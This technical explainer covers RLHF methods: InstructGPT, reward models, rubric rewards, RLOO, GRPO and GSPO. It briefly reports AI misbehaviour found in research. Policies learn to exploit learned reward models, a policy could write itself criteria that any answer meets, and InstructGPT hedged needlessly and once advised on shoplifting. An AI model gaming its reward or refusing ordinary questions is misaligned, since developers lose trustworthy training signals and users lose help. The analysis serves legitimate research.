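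Labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a supervised model, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the 6.7B feedback model. Labellers found these feedback-model pairs harder to judge, agreeing with one another on only about 60% of them, but the 6.7B reward model still matched their choices 62% of the time. On Reddit posts, the feedback models even had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, so a researcher relying on ROUGE would have wrongly concluded that the training had made the summaries worse.

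ROUGE was also a poor target for training. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries for each post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, then repeated this with their reward models. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less, and quality began to fall with far fewer samples. Later studies of summarisation have mostly relied on human or model judges.

### The cost, and a missing comparison

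Reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days. Collecting the training labels took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' time.

That expense complicates the headline comparison, because the supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users happened to write, while the feedback models drew on thousands of hours of careful, paid judgement. A fairer comparison would use a supervised model trained on summaries that the same labellers had spent the same time writing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that collecting such summaries would have been prohibitively expensive. Their experiment shows that preference training can produce better summaries than the demonstrations a model learned from, but not how much of the gain came from learning from comparisons and how much from better human data.

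## InstructGPT and later assistants: one reward for many tasks

In the 2020 experiments, every prompt asked for a short summary of a Reddit post. The researchers could teach labellers what makes a good summary, and the reward model had to score only summary quality. Two years later, OpenAI applied the same three stages to requests of every kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, and trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow users' instructions. They named these models InstructGPT.

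One reward model now had to score stories, rewritten paragraphs and answers to factual questions. Labellers compared only responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons did not determine whether a good story should score higher than a good factual answer. This does little harm in PPO because its value network supplies a separate baseline for each prompt.

### What people asked for

Most of the prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. Labellers wrote the prompts for the first version because customers had rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training.

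Labellers sorted the reward model's prompts by purpose. Open-ended generation, such as writing a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, made up 46%, followed by questions that relied on the model's own knowledge (12%), brainstorming (11%), chat (8%), rewriting (7%) and summarising (4%). Most of these requests have no single correct answer.

About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked completions for 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts and needed no further labels.

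### Ranking several answers at once

Labellers ranked between four and nine completions for each prompt. A ranking of K completions contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four completions give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

The team first shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as separate examples, as if each were new evidence. The reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine completions, each one appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times. The solution was to put every pair from a prompt into the same update and average the usual Bradley–Terry loss over them:

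loss = −(1 / N) · Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where N = K(K − 1)/2

Suppose the reward model gives four completions the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeller ranked them in that order. Of the six pairs, three differ by 1, two by 2 and one by 3, and the average loss is 0.21. If the labeller had ranked the second completion above the first, the loss on that pair would rise from 0.31 to 1.31, and the average to 0.37. Processing the six pairs together takes less computation than processing them separately, because the network scores each completion once and reuses that score in every pair that includes it.

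InstructGPT used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter version could fit the data better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network.

### What labellers preferred

Labellers significantly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size, and even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. At 175B, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that gap reflects how awkward GPT-3 was to use, since InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% when the researchers put examples of good behaviour before GPT-3's prompt.

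The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is better evidence about the effect of preference training itself. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with the 175B supervised model, which had learned from demonstrations by the project's own labellers. Stiennon and colleagues had no baseline trained on demonstrations by their own labellers. The InstructGPT comparison is still inexact, because the labellers did not spend equal time on demonstrations and rankings.

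The choice of training prompts also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks phrased as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for.

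InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41%. But it hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

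### The alignment tax and PPO-ptx

Reinforcement learning lowered the policy's scores on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that the researchers call an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use models that were more capable but lacked this training.

Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary language-model training to the objective:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ] + γ · E[ log π_θ(z) ]

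The first term is the reward minus the KL penalty, where β = 0.02. In the second term, which has weight γ = 27.8, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and raising log π_θ(z) means predicting that text better. Each update added the gradients of the two terms and used eight pretraining texts for every completion the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained this way.

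The table gives scores for the 175B models when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

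PPO-ptx recovered all the performance that plain PPO lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the performance lost on DROP and translation. It also beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labellers liked its answers about as much as plain PPO's.

PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8 without reinforcement learning, so most of the loss probably came from training on demonstrations.

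Simply raising the KL penalty was not enough to preserve the 1.3B model's old abilities. Even with β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, the test scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, which seldom resemble a reading test, whereas the pretraining term covers a far wider range of text.

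Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Whose preferences the labels represent

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. In a survey of 19 of them, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The contractors worked almost entirely on English text.

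The researchers influenced the labellers' choices. As in the summarisation project, they favoured labellers who agreed with them, wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common in the industry, where annotators supply the judgements but a project manager or client often decides which values those judgements should serve. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since they determined which requests the model was trained on. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees and their contacts.

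The labellers also had to guess what each customer wanted, without seeing where the answer would appear. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a label from only one person. Averaging over such disagreements may be the wrong aim. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text affects a minority group, its members' preferences should perhaps count for more.

Some evidence suggests that the training captured more than the quirks of these 40 people. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In another test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 70% of the choices of others. However, the new labellers came from the same two companies, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that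 workforce.

The labelling instructions changed between training and evaluation. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, labellers prioritised helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the trained model suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. A single score hides such trade-offs, and later researchers trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm.

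### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers could train models on mathematics and programming using rewards from programs that check the answers. There is no such check for stories, advice and ordinary conversation, and developers have handled these in quite different ways.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025, without learned rewards. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team applied GRPO, a policy-gradient method without a value network, directly to a pretrained model, using rules to reward correct answers and the right format. The team avoided neural reward models because they had found that policies may learn to exploit them in large-scale training. They also abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps, partly because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. Rule-based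 rewards work when an answer is right or wrong, but they can't determine which of two decent stories is better.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of their models, along with the final weights. Their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO stage used 200,000 prompts, many of them from ordinary chat. For each prompt, the preferred completion came from Qwen 3 32B, a fairly strong open model, and the rejected one came from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two.

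Olmo was trained on pairs of answers because further supervised training on the stronger model's answers alone made it worse. It had little left to learn by imitation, but contrasting those same answers with poor ones still improved it.

The last stage used a modified GRPO on roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked answers where they could, and a judge model scored the rest. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers with those of a fixed model, the 7B model's score rose from 43.9 after supervised training to 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can verify, DPO lowered its score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.2. These results suggest that reinforcement learning added much more where programs could check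 the answers, though it might have done more for chat if DPO had not come first.

DeepSeek's next generation of models departs further from InstructGPT. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each domain with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores an answer. The policy itself acts as this reward model, judging answers with rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. The developers report robust scores from few human annotations, but their account of the method includes no comparison with a scalar reward model.

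They then merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which minimises

loss = Σ_i w_i · KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_i is a specialist and w_i its weight. The final model writes a completion, and training moves its probability for every possible next token towards the specialist's. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, with a specialist in place of the reference model and no reward. In the finished model, preferences learned from rubrics therefore arrive second-hand, through the specialists.

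| Model | Algorithm | Source of the training signal | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO-ptx | Reward model trained on human rankings | After supervised fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Rules for accuracy and format | Directly on the pretrained model |
| Olmo 3 Think | DPO, then modified GRPO | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, then programs and a judge model | Second and third stages, after supervised fine-tuning |
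| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO, then distillation | Programs where possible, otherwise the policy as judge with rubrics | Training of specialists, before the merger |

People ranked all the answers used to train InstructGPT's reward model. In Olmo 3 Think and DeepSeek-V4, much of that judgement comes from other models or from whoever wrote the criteria. This requires much less labelling, but any bias in the judge model becomes part of the reward.

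### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric states in advance what makes an answer good, and a judge model checks the answer against each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a typical formula, for training models to write research reports. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, the software divides by 4, and the reward is the weighted average:

R = Σ w_c · s_c / Σ w_c

where w_c is the importance of criterion c and s_c its score between 0 and 1.

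Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The completion describes the problem well and asks for a repair "soon".

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Score out of 1 | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the fault and when it began | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Asks for a repair by a definite date | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Keeps a polite tone | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

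The reward is 4.75 / 6, or 0.79. An otherwise identical email that names a date might get full marks on the second criterion, for a reward of 0.96, and training would then favour it. Making the first email perfectly polite would have raised its reward by only 0.04, so the weights matter as much as the criteria.

Rubric-based rewards vary in their details. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric half of the total reward and divides the rest among format, citations and use of search. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and writes a short reason. For some criteria, the judge only extracts a value from the answer and a program marks it, which removes one source of judge error.

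The early results are positive but modest. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), training a 4B model on 2,460 science questions with rubrics raised its scores by 2.4 to 4.9 points on four sets of questions. A judge model marked the open-ended answers, so some of the gain could come from learning what judge models score highly. But the score also improved on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

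*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On 81 validation prompts, 30 answers met every criterion after training, up from 21. The researchers chose the best of ten checkpoints using those same prompts, which biases the result upward. The answers also became a third shorter, whereas those of the 2020 summarisation policies had become longer.

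Writing good criteria for every prompt takes a lot of work, so some researchers have the policy write its own. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded for meeting its own rubric could choose a few criteria that almost any answer satisfies. Its training method therefore also scores each answer against a rubric that the policy did not write.

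## Training without a value network: RLOO and GRPO

PPO's separate value network takes substantial memory and compute. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference training can do without the value network and most of PPO's other components. Its method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), gives REINFORCE a better baseline by sampling several completions of each prompt. DeepSeek's GRPO drops the value network in a similar way and has become especially popular for training models to reason.

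### The whole completion as one action

The simulated robots in PPO's original tests started with random policies, so it made sense to accept some bias in the gradient in exchange for less noise. A language model that has been through SFT starts with a much better policy. Ahmadian and colleagues measured how one such model, based on Llama 7B, spreads its probability over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a reply, it gave about 60% to the most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16. Because the policy in practice chooses among a handful of tokens at each step, the researchers expected its gradients to be much less noisy than the vocabulary size suggests.

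They also pointed out that the tokens before the end marker earn nothing except their share of the KL penalty. Nothing random happens between tokens either, because the new state is always the old text plus the token the policy picked. One can therefore treat the whole completion as a single action with a single reward, which researchers call a bandit problem.

This gives every token the same advantage, as plain REINFORCE does, and leaves the objective unchanged. The three-token summary used earlier to explain PPO ("Need", "advice" and the end marker) had a total reward of 0.98. With a baseline of 0.50, REINFORCE gives all three tokens an advantage of 0.48, whereas PPO gave them 0.45, 0.19 and 0.31. The accuracy of PPO's advantages depends on the accuracy of the value network's predictions.

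### Taking PPO apart

To test the argument, Ahmadian and colleagues removed PPO's parts one at a time. They began with λ, the setting that determines how far PPO relies on the value network's intermediate predictions. They trained Llama 7B on a dataset of conversations with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. A higher λ adds noise but reduces bias, so for this model the noise did less harm than the bias.

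Clipping had little effect in these experiments. It was active less than 5% of the time on average across all datasets and models. Turning it off, and then also removing the probability ratio, did not lower the reward and may have raised it slightly.

The clipping result depends partly on the training setup, which took only two gradient steps on each batch, so the policy had little opportunity to drift from the version that generated the text. Stiennon and colleagues went through each batch four times. A developer who reuses text more heavily, or trains on text from an older copy of the policy, has more need for clipping.

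With λ at 1 and no clipping or probability ratio, PPO reduces to what the paper calls the vanilla policy gradient. This method still trains a value network, but uses it only as a baseline for each token.

### The leave-one-out baseline

The simplest replacement for a value network is a running average of all rewards seen so far in training. This average doesn't account for differences between prompts, so nearly every answer will look good if the prompt is easy and bad if it is hard.

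RLOO samples k completions of the same prompt and compares each with the others. Kool, van Hoof and Welling had proposed the estimator in 2019. For completion i the advantage is

A_i = R_i − (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ_{j ≠ i} R_j

and the gradient estimate is the average over the group:

(1 / k) · Σ_i A_i · ∇log π_θ(y_i | x)

R_i is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Suppose four completions have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average reward of the other three is 3.67 for the first completion, 3.33 for the second, 3 for the third and 2 for the last, so the advantages are −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4.

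RLOO leaves a completion's own reward out of its baseline because a baseline that depends on the completion can bias the gradient. The other completions for the prompt are sampled independently, so their average reward is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected reward on that prompt, and using it as the baseline keeps the gradient unbiased.

With only two completions, the estimate becomes

((R_1 − R_2) / 2) · (∇log π_θ(y_1 | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_2 | x))

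This raises the probability of the better completion and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the gap between their rewards, so equal rewards produce no update.

RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps only the highest-reward completion from the same samples and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on it. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, it trains only on the last completion, and the update would be the same if that completion's reward were 3.1.

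### Win rates

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contains pairs of assistant replies labeled with the one a person preferred. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and repeated the dialogue experiment with Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared each policy's text with the reference summary or, for dialogue, with the reply people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

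| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 completions | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 completions | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 completions | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 completions | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
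| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO has the best result in every column. REINFORCE, which uses one advantage for the whole completion, did at least as well as the vanilla policy gradient, which uses a learned baseline for every token. This supports the claim that treating each token as a separate action adds little here.

Some of the gaps are small. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way, so RLOO and RAFT are effectively tied on the Llama dialogues when both use four completions. More completions didn't always help, since RLOO did better with two than with four on the Pythia dialogues.

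Adding random noise to each reward, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5, made the difference between RLOO and RAFT clearer. At the two higher levels, RAFT's training reward fell much further than RLOO's. Noise can easily change which completion scores highest, and RAFT then imitates the wrong one. In RLOO, the noise makes each update less accurate but cancels out on average, because it is independent of the completion's text. Many errors in real reward models do depend on the text, which makes them harder to handle. A reward model that overrates long summaries does so consistently, so averaging over more samples will not remove the error.

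### A weak PPO baseline

PPO's 32.0% win rate on the Llama dialogues is suspiciously low. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, about 60 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 was asked only which reply was more helpful, and a reply of a dozen words will often lose that comparison. PPO also ended with a lower reward than the other policy-gradient methods, although they were all maximising the same reward. Either PPO suits this task badly or this version of it was poorly set up.

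PPO could have been poorly tuned. The researchers tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO. This probably made no difference, because they left out the highest rate for PPO and ended up using the lowest, 10⁻⁶, for every method. But they tried nothing below 10⁻⁶, and a lower rate might have suited PPO better. PPO also has many small implementation choices that affect output length. For example, Huang and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each batch made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate.

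Other researchers have got much better results from PPO on the Reddit summaries. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces a rival method, lists a win rate of 77.6% for Huang and colleagues' 6.9B PPO model and 77.9% for Ahmadian and colleagues' RLOO model, though Huang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-3.5. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) gives a closer comparison. The company trained RLOO from Huang and colleagues' supervised model and reward model, with two completions per prompt, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the reference summaries 78.7% of the time. Ahmadian and colleagues reported 74.2% with two completions. PPO and RLOO seem to perform about equally well on this task when both are implemented carefully.

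The figures for PPO vary just as much on smaller models. *REBEL* reports that PPO raised a 2.8B Pythia model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 28.2% to 67.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports a smaller rise, from 48.5% to 57.3%, for a model of the same size with the same judge. Both papers use PPO as a baseline for a new method, which gives researchers little reason to spend weeks tuning it.

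Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to compare algorithms more fairly by giving each the same tuning budget. They trained 2B Gemma models with 17 algorithms, trying three values for each of three settings, in more than 3,500 runs. They measured how often a 7B judge model preferred each algorithm's best model to the supervised model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
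|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

PPO is again well behind. With only 200 prompts, the sampling error is about 7 points either way, so the order of the top three on summaries could be chance, but PPO's deficit of about 10 points on both tasks probably isn't. The judge's accuracy of only about 70% adds further uncertainty. The researchers tuned PPO's learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature (which controls how random the text is), but not the settings peculiar to PPO, namely λ, the clipping range and the number of passes through each batch.

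Some evidence also comes from larger models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that both algorithms improved a 70B Llama model, but that REINFORCE had "a marked advantage" and reached a much higher reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used RLOO for its own 70B model because of that result. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts marked by a judge model, the score rose from 62.4 to 69.8, 80.7 or 87.0, depending on which of three reward models was used in training. That 17-point spread is larger than most of the reported gaps between algorithms.

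The case for RLOO over PPO is therefore stronger on memory and speed than on quality. Hugging Face's developers found that RLOO used 50–70% less memory than PPO, and ran twice as fast at 1B parameters and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. The speedup shrinks with more completions per prompt, because generating them is slow. *REBEL* found RLOO with four completions slow and memory-intensive.

### GRPO and the spread of a group

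GRPO also samples a group of completions for each prompt, usually a larger one, and gives each completion a single advantage. It subtracts the mean of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of completions in the group. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the four completions were much closer in quality, their rewards might be 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5.

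| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4.00 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.5 | −0.27, −0.13, 0, 0.40 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |

The gaps between rewards are ten times smaller in the second group, so RLOO's advantages are too. GRPO's advantages are unchanged because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same factor.

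Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cause trouble with a learned reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 5 points between the best and worst completions means that people should prefer the best one 99% of the time, while a gap of 0.5 means 62%. Reward models also often disagree with people, and most of their mistakes are likely to occur when the gap is small. If four completions are equally good and their scores differ only through error, RLOO makes a small update in a random direction, while GRPO scales the errors up and makes a full-sized update.

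Random errors make training noisier but tend to cancel over many prompts, while systematic errors do not cancel. If the reward model's bias towards length adds half a point to the score of the longest of four equally good replies, GRPO pushes the policy towards longer replies as strongly as it would push towards a reply that was better by 5 points.

Dividing advantages by a standard deviation is not a problem in itself. Huang and colleagues' PPO also does this, but it computes the standard deviation over a batch containing many different prompts, so when a prompt's completions barely differ, their advantages stay small relative to those of other prompts.

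GRPO's scaling makes more sense when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four attempts are correct, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect, and there is little doubt that the success is real. RLOO also favours the rare success, but less strongly, with advantages of 0.57 and 1 in the same two cases.

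In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a version without the division, called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They objected that GRPO gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. Lambert points out a drawback of their change, which reduces the influence of the hardest problems, where one attempt in the group succeeds.

Without the division, the advantage is just r_i minus the group mean, and this is the RLOO advantage up to a constant. To see this, write S for the sum of all G rewards. Then

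A_i(RLOO) = r_i − (S − r_i) / (G − 1) = (G · r_i − S) / (G − 1) = (G / (G − 1)) · (r_i − S / G)

and S / G is the group mean. With four completions the constant is 4/3. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 differ from their mean by −2, −1, 0 and 3, and multiplying by 4/3 gives −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4, as before. Including a completion's own reward in the baseline therefore only shrinks the update slightly. If every group has the same size, a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

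### Where GRPO puts the KL penalty

The match is between the advantages only. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from each completion's reward before it compares them, so a completion that strays far from the reference model has a lower advantage. In its standard form, GRPO compares the raw rewards and subtracts the penalty afterwards, as a separate term in the objective:

J = (1 / G) · Σ_i (1 / |y_i|) · Σ_t [ min(ρ_{i,t} · A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL_{i,t} ]

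Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in completion i, ρ_{i,t} is PPO's probability ratio for token t, and KL_{i,t} is the divergence from the reference model at that token.

GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unscaled. Dividing the rewards by s changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by s. The effective coefficient is 1.87β for the group with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, but only 0.187β for the group with 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5. So the penalty does least to keep the policy close to the reference model on prompts where the reward model scores the completions almost equally. In RLOO, the effective coefficient is β for every prompt.

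The factor 1 / |y_i| averages over the tokens of each completion, so training discourages each token of a long bad reply less than each token of an equally bad short one. With an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.05 in a reply of 20 tokens but only −0.01 in a reply of 100. Lambert notes that this averaging comes from common practice and is not part of the formal derivation of the loss.

Setting β to zero, as many developers of reasoning models do, removes the first problem but not the second.

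### One ratio per completion

GRPO keeps PPO's per-token clipping, which affects tokens unevenly depending on their probability. With an upper clipping limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach the limit, since that would require a probability of 1.08. A token that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 has a ratio of 1.5, so if its advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient. This may prevent the policy from learning an unusual but important step in an argument. Lambert describes this as a failure of both PPO and GRPO. The ratios are especially erratic in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

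If the whole completion is the action, its probability ratio is the product of all the token ratios, so small errors multiply. Hugging Face's developers had this problem with RLOO, which they had built on top of their PPO code. They used a 16-bit number format to save memory, and the same policy gave slightly different probabilities when generating a text and when scoring it for training. If each of 50 tokens comes out 0.5% more probable the second time, the completion's ratio is 1.005^50, or about 1.28, and clipping can discard the whole completion before the policy has changed. In their runs, clipping removed about 3% of the batch with PPO and 20–40% with RLOO. Taking more gradient steps on each batch hardly changed the figure for RLOO, which suggests that rounding, rather than changes in the policy, caused the clipping.

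Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later variant of GRPO, also uses one ratio per completion but corrects it for length:

ρ_i = ( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1 / |y_i|)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the rounding example it is 1.005, well inside the clipping range. One unusual token can no longer dominate the update. Clipping keeps or discards the whole completion, which matches how the reward is assigned.

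The same clipping range limits the policy far less when it applies to the mean ratio across tokens. In a 100-token completion, a mean ratio of 1.2 means the policy has become about 80 million times as likely to write that exact text (1.2^100). GSPO therefore needs a much narrower range than PPO to limit the policy to a similar extent.

### The case for finer credit

RLOO, GRPO and GSPO all give every token in a completion the same advantage, on the assumption that this is good enough. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this assumption on short texts. In the one setting where they report lengths, their RLOO policies wrote about 60 tokens per reply. In a reply of several paragraphs, one score covers many separate choices, so it takes more samples to find out which ones mattered.

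Several groups have therefore tried the opposite approach, dividing the reward more finely. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), a direct response to Ahmadian and colleagues, agrees that a single reward at the end suits PPO badly, but concludes that the reward should change rather than the algorithm. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization, derives a reward for every token from preference data and then trains with PPO. SCAR (2025) divides the reward model's score among the tokens using Shapley values, a formula from game theory that divides a group's joint payoff according to what each member adds.

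Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that going straight to tokens is a mistake. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and those are properties of sentences. Dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens may just spread the noise around. Their method works in two steps:

1. It replaces each sentence of a reply with several alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes. From these changes it estimates how much each sentence matters and divides the score among the sentences, using a bargaining formula that stops one sentence from taking nearly everything. A reply with a score of 3 might be split into 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.
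2. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It learns to do this during reinforcement learning, with no labels for individual tokens.

The shares always add up to the original score, and the reward model stays as it was.

They trained Gemma 2 9B on Anthropic's dialogue data and compared the full method with ordinary PPO, SCAR, and versions that used only one of the two steps. GPT-4o-mini and a 7B reward model each judged the replies. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that the full method won and lost; the rest were ties.

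| Full method against | GPT-4o-mini: won, lost | 7B reward model: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score per reply | 53.0, 36.5 | 51.1, 39.5 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5, 35.4 | 49.5, 44.6 |
| Token shares only | 48.6, 41.6 | 52.2, 43.5 |
| SCAR | 48.1, 43.1 | 45.8, 44.1 |

The full method clearly beat ordinary PPO with both judges, so finer credit assignment seems to help. Its lead over SCAR is small and almost disappears when the reward model is the judge.

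The table gives less support for sentences as the right unit. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the full method beat the sentence-only version by more than it beat ordinary PPO, which suggests that sentence shares alone added nothing to reply quality. The reward model's scores suggest that they did help. The training runs give better evidence for sentences. In the first half of training, the sentence-only version reached a higher reward than the token-only version while staying closer to the reference model. The token-only version was also more likely to become unstable early in training at high learning rates.

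The full method also finished further from the reference model than any of the others, so some of its advantage may come from moving further rather than in a better direction. It also takes more compute, because the reward model has to score many altered versions of every reply. The baseline was PPO with a value network, which did badly in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues did not include RLOO in their main comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against a method that uses less compute and had already beaten PPO.

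## Policy gradients against direct preference optimisation

Policy-gradient methods sample text from the policy and score it throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on recorded preference pairs, much as one would train a classifier, without sampling or scoring new text.

### The derivation

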